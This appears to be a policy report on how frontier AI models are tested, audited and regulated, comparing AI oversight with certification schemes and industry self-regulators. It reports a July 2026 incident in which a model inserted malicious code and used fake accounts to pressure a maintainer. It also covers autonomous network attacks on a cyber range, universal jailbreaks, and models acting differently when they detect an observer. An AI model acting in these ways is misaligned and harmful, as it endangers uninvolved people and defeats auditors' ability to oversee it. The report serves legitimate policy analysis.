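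The December attacks were cheap. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

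A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed 12 times in a row in about one test out of 20, so success in every run does not prove a success rate of 100%. But that difference hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

#### What the December result shows

The institute made a mistake with the network's router that let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can break in from outside. The next version of the range will test these abilities separately.

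Other conditions made the attack easier. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching. The machines lacked the latest security updates. The testers had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. This may have helped the model, since its goal was to obtain a login secret.

Some conditions made the attack harder. The models had no internet access and no human helper, and the small network had no cloud services or real users to exploit. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

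The comparison between models is stronger evidence than the absolute result. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, although it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The mistake with the router does not explain why the two newer models succeeded every time.

OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were also off, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The result therefore does not show how much help an ordinary customer could get from the public version. A regulator deciding on a release would also need to know that, and would have to test the safeguards separately to find out.

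Rapid progress makes it hard to write such a test into a rule. The institute expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it on its first use. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the pace surprised the institute. A regulation that named a particular range might be useless by the time it took effect, so a standards body would need a permanent team to build new ones.

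### The incident in July 2026

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. During the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations in July 2026, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

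The institute published an incident report, then tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. It also studied why the model had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic did its own analysis. This openness compares well with the secrecy around the American framework. But because even one of the world's most experienced testers lost control of a model in this way, a new American body should inspect commercial evaluators' facilities before letting them run such tests.

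### What companies changed after the tests

The best evidence of practical effects concerns safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of these had led to fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that British and American government testers had found a jailbreak so serious that it restructured part of its safeguards. Both accounts come from the companies, but neither company had an obvious reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

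The institute also measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards on many subjects. The time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute may have contributed to this increase, but developers were also working on the problem. The testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried.

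No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a release because of the institute's results. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for users who wanted fuller access. The institute had finished its tests a few days earlier, but Thesis9 does not report that OpenAI made these changes because of them. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber risk "Critical", the highest level on its own scale, and the institute's results supported that rating.

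Companies can also respond differently to similar results. The institute found roughly equal hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had restricted its model while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. Sceptics used the comparison to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Without an agreed limit on hacking ability, the tests could not settle which company had made the right decision.

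The results affected official advice more directly. After the December report, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their defences.

### Late access and the missing law

Companies have not always let the institute test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, that most of the leading developers had not given the institute early access. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Time reported that Google had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. In both cases, the institute had no legal remedy for the lack of early access.

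The institute's access to some models improved in 2026. It reported on Mythos Preview in the month the model was announced, when CISA still had no access to it, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. But the institute's access also depends on the US government. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear to have covered the institute's British staff.

Testers can readily access open-weight models, which the AI Security Institute found to be 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in 2025. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute warned that this did not show whether open models would match the later jump in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

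The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing promises into legal duties and make the institute more independent of government. They then postponed the bill more than once. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. The £120 million announced the next day was for testing, research and standards, and HM Treasury did not say it came with any new powers over developers.

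A law could require a company to give the institute access to its model before selling it in Britain. This would work best against companies that give access late, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would be less effective against an American developer willing to postpone its British launch, and it could not override an American export ban. The institute might also lose some of the goodwill that voluntary testing depends on.

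### Institutes in Asia and Canada

Several other governments founded institutes after Britain did. None of those in the table can force a developer to hand over a model.

| Country | Founded | Where it sits | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A government agency for information technology | Guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Research and tests in several languages |
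| South Korea | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute | Research and advice to government |
| Canada | November 2024 | The federal industry department | Grants and government research |
| China | February 2025 | A network of universities and research organisations | International meetings; its members' own research |

Japan's institute has concentrated on evaluation methods. In September 2024 it published a guide to what an AI safety evaluation should cover and another on red-teaming. A Japanese company can use both without sending its model to anyone. The guides help businesses that build products on other companies' models, but the government does not learn from them what the newest frontier model can do.

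Singapore has specialised in languages and cultures that American developers test less thoroughly. In late 2024 its media regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models. English-only tests can miss stereotypes that a model avoids in English but repeats in another language.

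South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis because the country's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for it. The science ministry has the power to enforce that law. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and much of the work is done through research grants. The grants build expertise, but academics funded by them cannot easily drop their projects to examine a new model within days.

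China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. It has mainly represented China in international discussions and has not published tests of unreleased models comparable to the British ones, though some of its members test models themselves. The Chinese government exercises its legal power over AI services through the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, rather than the association.

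Britain leads because its institute has more money, technical staff who can build their own tests, and working relationships with the companies that make the leading models. Legal power explains little of this lead, since the British institute lacks it, as do the others. A new American body would have relationships with the companies from the start, since most of them are American, but it would need a far larger budget than CAISI's to match Britain's funding and technical staff.

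### The joint tests of the international network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. The members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, but not China. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

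Its first joint test was a small pilot in 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. They found that slight differences in method could affect the results. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions, which is a problem for any plan in which countries accept each other's approvals.

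Japan and Singapore led the next exercise, and the network published the results in June 2025. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The tests covered five areas, including privacy, violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The testers also used a language model to grade the answers, and found that people still had to check its grades.

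A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. One part tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and another tested their hacking ability. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because an agent can take a harmful action, such as opening a private file, and still give a harmless final answer. So the testers had to examine each step the agent took.

The models in the first two exercises were open-weight. Joint tests of an unreleased model would be harder because each extra government increases the risk of a leak. Britain has made it easier for others to repeat its work by publishing Inspect, its testing software. In June 2026 it released more of the code behind its evaluations. It agreed in May to share research findings with Australia's institute, and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June.

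## Checking compliance through laboratories, auditors and certificates

The government institutes measure what models can do, but none certifies that a model or its developer meets a standard. In other industries, private laboratories and auditors do most of this certification. In theory, customers can trust their certificates because someone else has checked that the assessors are competent and honest. Frontier AI has no equivalent system. Six developers have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but there are no agreed rules on who may do the audits or what they should look for.

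### The chain of trust

Suppose a company wants to sell the US government software that encrypts files. Before agencies can use the software to protect sensitive information, it has to go through a programme that NIST has run with the Canadian government since 1995:

1. NIST publishes the standard, FIPS 140-3, which covers matters such as how the software creates and stores its secret keys.
2. An accreditor, in this case another NIST programme, approves laboratories. Its assessors check each laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and its independence from the companies whose products it tests.
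3. The company hires one of these laboratories, which tests the software and writes a report.
4. NIST and its Canadian partner review the report and issue a certificate for that version of the software. They can revoke the certificate later, and buyers can look it up on a public list.

Accreditation is approval of an assessor, while certification is approval of a product or company. Without accreditation, a laboratory could attract customers by passing everyone who paid. Accreditors in different countries inspect each other.

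### Certifying products

Laboratories in NIST's encryption programme found security flaws in about half of the first 164 products, and the manufacturers had to fix them before they could get a certificate.

The main weakness is the waiting time. By 2024 a product could wait more than a year for NIST's review after the laboratory had finished its tests. NIST began issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of the usual five, after a lighter review. It is also trying to automate parts of the testing.

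These delays can make customers less safe. A certificate covers one version, so a company that repairs a flaw may have to sell an uncertified product until NIST approves the change. Its government customers must then choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer one that they are not supposed to use. NIST created a shorter procedure for such repairs, but any certificate for software that changes often has this problem.

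Common Criteria, an international scheme from the 1990s, covers a wider range of products, including operating systems and smart cards. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, a government body issues the certificate, and more than 30 countries recognise the result. An evaluation could cost several hundred thousand dollars and take up to two years, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2006, so the manufacturer might be selling a newer version by the time it ended.

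A Common Criteria certificate can also cover less than a buyer expects. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at the fourth of seven levels, against requirements written for a well-managed and non-hostile group of users. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread over the internet to huge numbers of computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was still accurate, because it did not cover attacks by hostile outsiders.

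### Certifying companies

FedRAMP, which the US government set up in 2011, checks the security of cloud services. A provider pays an accredited assessor, and a federal agency uses the assessor's report to decide whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the work. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that providers put their authorisation costs at between $300,000 and $3.7 million. The process often took more than a year. In 2025 the General Services Administration began a redesign that relies more on automated evidence, and said it had cut the final review from over a year to about five weeks.

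The Pentagon used to let its contractors score their own security on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant it hired the next year put the score at −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims over this and other security failures.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is supposed to prevent such errors. Contractors that handle more sensitive information must hire an accredited assessor to check 110 requirements every three years, and a senior official must confirm compliance every year. The Pentagon estimated that this would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. A contractor that meets at least 80% of the requirements can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix most kinds of remaining problem. Assessors may not certify a company that they recently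 advised. The Pentagon announced the scheme in 2019, but under its rules outside assessments start to become a general condition of new contracts on 10 November 2026.

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote the payment card standard, PCI DSS, and enforce it without relying on a government. They do this through contracts with banks, which pass the requirements on to shops. The largest merchants need an assessment every year, usually from an approved assessor they hire, while most small shops fill in a questionnaire. Banks can reportedly charge merchants $5,000 to $100,000 a month for failing to comply, and a shop could lose the ability to take cards.

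Britain's Cyber Essentials is much cheaper. Since 2014, companies have been able to certify that they use five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt security updates. The smallest companies pay £320 plus tax for an assessor to check their answers to a questionnaire. A more expensive version includes technical tests. The certificate lasts a year, and some government contracts require it.

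In all six schemes, the organisation seeking the certificate normally chooses and pays the assessor.

| Scheme | Typical time | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST encryption programme | Over a year in 2024 | Federal agencies cannot rely on the product to protect sensitive data |
| Common Criteria | Months to two years | Loss of some government sales |
| FedRAMP | Over a year before the 2025 redesign | Loss of federal cloud business |
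| CMMC | Weeks for the assessment, often many months to prepare | Ineligibility for contracts that require the certificate |
| PCI DSS | Weeks or months, repeated yearly | Charges, or loss of card payments |
| Cyber Essentials | Days for the basic version | Ineligibility for some contracts |

### Whether certificates prevent breaches

The most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials. The British government says that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Companies that get certified are probably more careful in other ways too, which probably explains part of the difference. But researchers at Lancaster University found in 2015 that the scheme's five controls would block or reduce nearly all of the 200 common vulnerabilities they examined. These results suggest that basic protections work and that an inexpensive check can encourage companies to use them.

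The evidence for the payment card standard is worse. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and hackers stole the details of 40 million cards within three months. Heartland, a payment processor, passed in April 2008 and announced a theft affecting about 130 million cards the following January. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had been found to be compliant at the time of its breach. This defence is almost impossible to disprove, because after a theft investigators will nearly always find some requirement that the company missed. Companies also fall out of compliance between assessments. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 43% were fully compliant in 2020 when it checked them partway through the year.

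Even thorough laboratories can miss the same flaw repeatedly. In 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab found a way to extract secret keys from Infineon security chips. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

Little public evidence shows whether FedRAMP reduces breaches, and CMMC is too new to judge. After Chinese hackers read US officials' Microsoft email in 2023, a federal review board recommended that FedRAMP have the power to conduct special reviews of approved services after serious incidents. An AI scheme would need that power from the start, because a certificate is of little use if nobody reconsiders it after an incident such as a model escaping its test environment.

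### The Cyber Trust Mark

The US government launched the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for connected devices such as baby monitors and doorbell cameras, without securing lasting support for it. The Federal Communications Commission approved the label in March 2024. Manufacturers would pay accredited laboratories to test their products, and shoppers could scan a code on the box to learn, for example, how long the manufacturer would provide security updates.

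President Biden's White House launched the label in January 2025. The commission had chosen the safety company UL Solutions to run the programme, but by June, under a new chairman, the commission was investigating the company over its ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, when no product yet carried the label.

Both Biden and Trump ordered the government to require the label on consumer devices it buys, starting in January 2027. This requirement could have given manufacturers a reason to take part, but they had nowhere to apply. Singapore started a similar scheme in 2020 and made it compulsory for Wi-Fi routers within months, so its laboratories had customers.

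### Certificates for models that change

An AI developer can change its product without training a new model. It might give the model internet access, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust the filters around it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A certifier would have to decide which of these changes require a new test. The laboratories could not keep up if every change required one, but if none did, a developer could get a product certified with strict safeguards and then turn them off.

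Issuing two certificates would be sensible. One could cover the developer's security, such as the protection of its weights, and last a year or more, because data centres and staff procedures change slowly. The other would cover the model's abilities and safeguards, and should expire after a few months, or sooner if the developer gives the model new tools or someone publishes a serious jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range went unsolved for only one round of tests, so a five-year certificate like NIST's would be far too long for a hacking test.

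Some auditors are moving towards more frequent checks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the accountants' association AICPA and the certification company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests are much more frequent than CMMC's three-year cycle, but they could still miss a whole generation of models, since Anthropic released the successors to Claude Mythos Preview after nine weeks.

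A model may also behave differently for an auditor. In August, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models were somewhat more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but the reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user, which makes the problem harder to detect.

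Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and reduce their emissions during it. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, similarly wants to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both random samples and staged tests, since ordinary use will rarely include an attempt to build a biological weapon, and a staged attempt may look like a test.

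### The auditors promised in the accord

The September accord set no deadline for hiring outside auditors. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force and agreed to one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

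The deadlines are in an odd order, because the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they hire the auditors who are supposed to assess those controls. The White House's term for them, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is "minimum internal standards". Unless the six companies agree on common standards, an auditor could find that two of them had each met their own, even if one company's were much lower.

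Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct. Under the accord, an auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships and what they did not examine, and to have someone else review the quality of their work.

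#### What the first assessors can see

Anthropic and OpenAI started before the December deadlines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, were starting to get "employee-like access". METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

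OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees it has not approved in advance, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI responded that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

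Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI and review its tests for problems such as deception. They will see the models' raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce otherwise controls the text, and can tell the public what OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions.

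The most worrying restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The public would therefore learn nothing from this audit about the type of model involved in July's Hugging Face breach. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, but publishing the findings would warn other companies more effectively than the committee can.

Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's promise. If he is right, the accord requires little. An auditor who can examine only what the company offers may report accurately and still miss the main danger.

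More access also puts auditors' independence at risk. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who have become their friends. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need to talk to employees, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Rotating auditors regularly would keep most of the benefit of close access and make such friendships less of a problem.

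#### Conflicts of interest

Transluce does not accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR does not take money from frontier developers. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but non-profits would struggle to audit every developer several times a year on donations. Commercial firms could do more work, but they often have other business with the developers they would audit. Accenture, for example, formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude.

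Personal ties are also common in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who understand these models best, so it makes more sense to require disclosure and keep individuals off work involving companies where they have close ties.

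### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing their own auditors. Factories normally hired the firms that measured their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement for half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

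The researchers changed several things at once, so central payment may not explain the whole improvement. Measuring a chimney's emissions twice is also easier than repeating a long audit of an AI company. Still, this is better evidence than the cybersecurity schemes offer, and it counts against letting AI developers choose and pay their auditors without outside checks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now test their own models or choose the outside testers. The organisation's separate plan for federally funded research centres would leave the final decision to government agencies, as FedRAMP does. Either plan would make it harder for a developer to replace a critical assessor with a lenient one.

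Supporters of independent verification organisations prefer a market for these checks. In the usual version, the government decides which risks matter and licenses private organisations to check whether developers control them. The organisations design their own tests and compete for customers. A certificate might also help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm caused by its model. Competition could produce better tests faster than a government committee would, but developers would have an incentive to pick the most lenient organisation. The government would need to compare the organisations' results and withdraw licenses from those that missed dangers others found.

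The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026, would put this idea into federal law. It would require independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal plan for such checks so far. OpenAI also supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

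Such a law could follow Gujarat in having developers pay into a common fund and an independent body assign auditors at random. But random assignment only works if there are enough qualified teams, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. At first, it may be more practical to let developers choose from an approved list and have CAISI repeat a sample of the tests without warning. Auditors would have more to lose by giving a client overly favorable results if they knew the government might check their work.

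## Industry self-regulation under government supervision

An auditor can report that an AI developer's controls are weak, but someone else has to write the rules for those controls and punish companies that ignore them. In several American industries, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) does both. The industry funds it, and a government agency supervises it and can overrule it. The AI proposals of 2026 would copy SROs that got their powers from Congress. Even with those powers, these SROs have often been slow or lenient.

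### How FINRA makes and enforces a rule

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 people who work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). FINRA might, for example, want every firm to encrypt its customers' files.

FINRA's staff would draft the rule, ask member firms and investors for comments, and take it to the board. FINRA would then file it with the SEC, which publishes the proposal. Under 15 U.S.C. § 78s, the SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule or open a fuller review, which can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. It rarely does, according to Thomas, but the possibility gives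 FINRA a reason to listen to the SEC.

Examiners then check whether firms comply. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns. An examiner who found unencrypted files might let the firm fix the problem or refer the case to enforcement staff. If the firm disputed the charge, a hearing panel, which can include people from other member firms, would decide the case. The firm could appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

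On appeal, the SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel a penalty, but it cannot increase one. If FINRA fails without a reasonable excuse to enforce its rules, the SEC can also limit FINRA's activities, suspend it for up to a year or remove the directors responsible.

#### Money, pay and the board

FINRA planned to spend $1.224 billion on operations in 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). Most of its money comes from fees that depend on each firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers, so Congress does not have to approve its funding each year. It can also pay far more than a government agency. Its chief executive's latest salary and bonus came to $3.61 million, and its chief information officer's to almost $1.6 million. Pay and benefits averaged roughly $290,000 per employee in 2025, including one-off payments to people who left.

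FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget so that its staff do not depend on them. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million, which the board could spend only on purposes such as training, technology and investor education. FINRA also approved $150 million in fee rebates for its members, about twice what it fined them. It could have afforded more examiners in a year when its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700, though returning surplus fees is not in itself a sign of leniency.

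FINRA's board has 22 seats, with ten reserved for the industry, eleven for public members with no material business relationship with a broker, and one for FINRA's chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) counts 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, and each group elects three governors, so a large firm's vote carries about 18 times as much weight as a small firm's. The board's chair since 2025 has been the chief operating officer of Raymond James, one of the large firms.

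### NERC and the power grid

The closest precedent for an AI cybersecurity body is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces rules for the high-voltage grid. Power companies founded it in 1968, after a major blackout in the north-east, and its rules were voluntary for almost four decades.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault kept the alarms in the local utility's control room from sounding. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. American and Canadian investigators found that the utility and others had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no authority to fine them. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, and Congress did so in August 2005.

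Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o*, every user, owner and operator of the main grid must follow a NERC standard once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved it. FERC depends on NERC for the text, which it cannot rewrite as the SEC can. It can send a standard back or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject. The statute also lets FERC take "necessary or appropriate" action to make NERC obey an order. That gives FERC somewhat more power than Thomas describes, who argues that it cannot impose consequences if NERC responds badly.

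A NERC penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC reports it to FERC, which can change or cancel it. FERC can also punish a company without waiting for NERC. The law requires FERC to respect NERC's technical expertise but to judge for itself how a standard affects competition. An AI law could usefully copy this rule, because a supervisor will usually know less about testing than the developers do and should trust them least on rules that affect their rivals.

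#### The cyber standards

FERC approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid in January 2008. Some of the current requirements are very specific, such as the rule that a utility must check for new security patches for its important systems at least once every 35 days. An auditor can use dated records to check whether the utility did this, which would be impossible if the standard only required something like "proportionate protections".

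The first version gave companies too much freedom by letting them decide which of their facilities were critical. The rules covered only the computers that those facilities depended on. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer complained that only 29% of the companies that owned or ran power plants had identified even one critical facility. Later versions set fixed criteria, such as a plant's generating capacity. AI developers would be similarly tempted to identify too few models if they could decide which ones were dangerous enough to need protection.

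NERC has also been slow. The table shows the time between FERC's order for a new or revised cyber standard and the first date companies had to comply or will have to.

| Subject | FERC's order | FERC's approval | First compliance date | Months from order to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major revision of the first standards | January 2008 | November 2013 | July 2016 | 102 |
| Security of suppliers | July 2016 | October 2018 | October 2020 | 51 |
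| Detecting intruders inside a network | January 2023 | June 2025 | October 2028 | 69 |

Part of the delay comes from voting, because a draft normally needs two-thirds support in a weighted ballot of the industry and other interested groups. In 2024, after voters rejected a draft on how wind and solar plants should respond to grid disturbances, NERC's board used a special power for the first time to get a standard finished before FERC's deadline. An AI body would need such a power from the beginning. Utilities also get years to change equipment at hundreds of sites, but AI developers with a few data centres would not need that long.

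An SRO may also leave its legal powers unused. After cold weather caused power cuts in Texas in 2011, NERC issued voluntary advice on protecting power plants from frost. Mandatory winter standards came only after a worse storm in February 2021 knocked out much of the state's generation and more than 200 people died.

#### Audits and penalties

Six regional bodies do most of the auditing for NERC. The companies that control the grid from minute to minute are audited at least every three years, and others are usually audited less often. When an auditor finds a violation, the regional body assesses the risk, NERC reviews the penalty, and FERC can approve it, change it or start its own case. The 2005 law set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, according to FERC, and adjustments for inflation have since raised it to more than $1.5 million.

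Actual penalties have been much smaller than those figures allow. The largest was $25 million, which Florida Power & Light agreed to pay in 2009 after a blackout the year before. The largest publicly known cyber penalty was $10 million in 2019, for 127 violations. NERC withheld the company's name, but the press identified it as Duke Energy, which earned that much revenue in less than four hours. Since 2020 FERC and NERC have kept notices of cyber penalties entirely confidential to avoid helping attackers, so the public cannot tell whether any have been larger.

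NERC's own budget was about $120 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of FINRA's but twelve times what Congress gives CAISI. The regional bodies have separate budgets. FERC approves the spending, and electricity customers ultimately pay for it.

### Peer review and insurance at nuclear plants

Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent that accident. INPO cannot fine anyone and has no government supervisor.

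INPO sends a team, including engineers from other power companies, to each plant about every two years. The team watches the staff at work, usually for about two weeks, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It is also expensive, because the insurer that the plant owners jointly own considers the grades when it sets premiums. In 2010 INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of about $100 million, roughly $1 million for each American reactor.

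American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO was only part of the reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, also tightened its rules, and owners earned more when their reactors ran reliably.

Peer pressure worked badly when a company could ignore it. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent a harsh letter to the board of the company that owned the plant, and its top executives soon left. Both INPO and the NRC also failed to catch damage in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel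 in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

AI developers could not easily copy the inspections. Most power companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a plant to another company's engineers. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and would lose a great deal if Anthropic's engineers saw its training methods.

The insurance is easier to adapt. Private insurers offer policies of only $500 million for nuclear accidents, according to Thomas. Above that, federal law makes the owners of every reactor share the cost of an accident at any plant, up to about $160 million per reactor. A similar law could make AI developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, which would give each a reason to report careless competitors.

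Ordinary cyber insurance is a less hopeful example. Thomas says insurers struggled for decades because information about attacks was secret and quickly went out of date. They eventually reduced customers' risk by requiring familiar protections such as multi-factor login and prompt patching. An AI insurer could probably enforce basic precautions too, but it would have little data for judging a new model's dangers.

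### Three designs for AI

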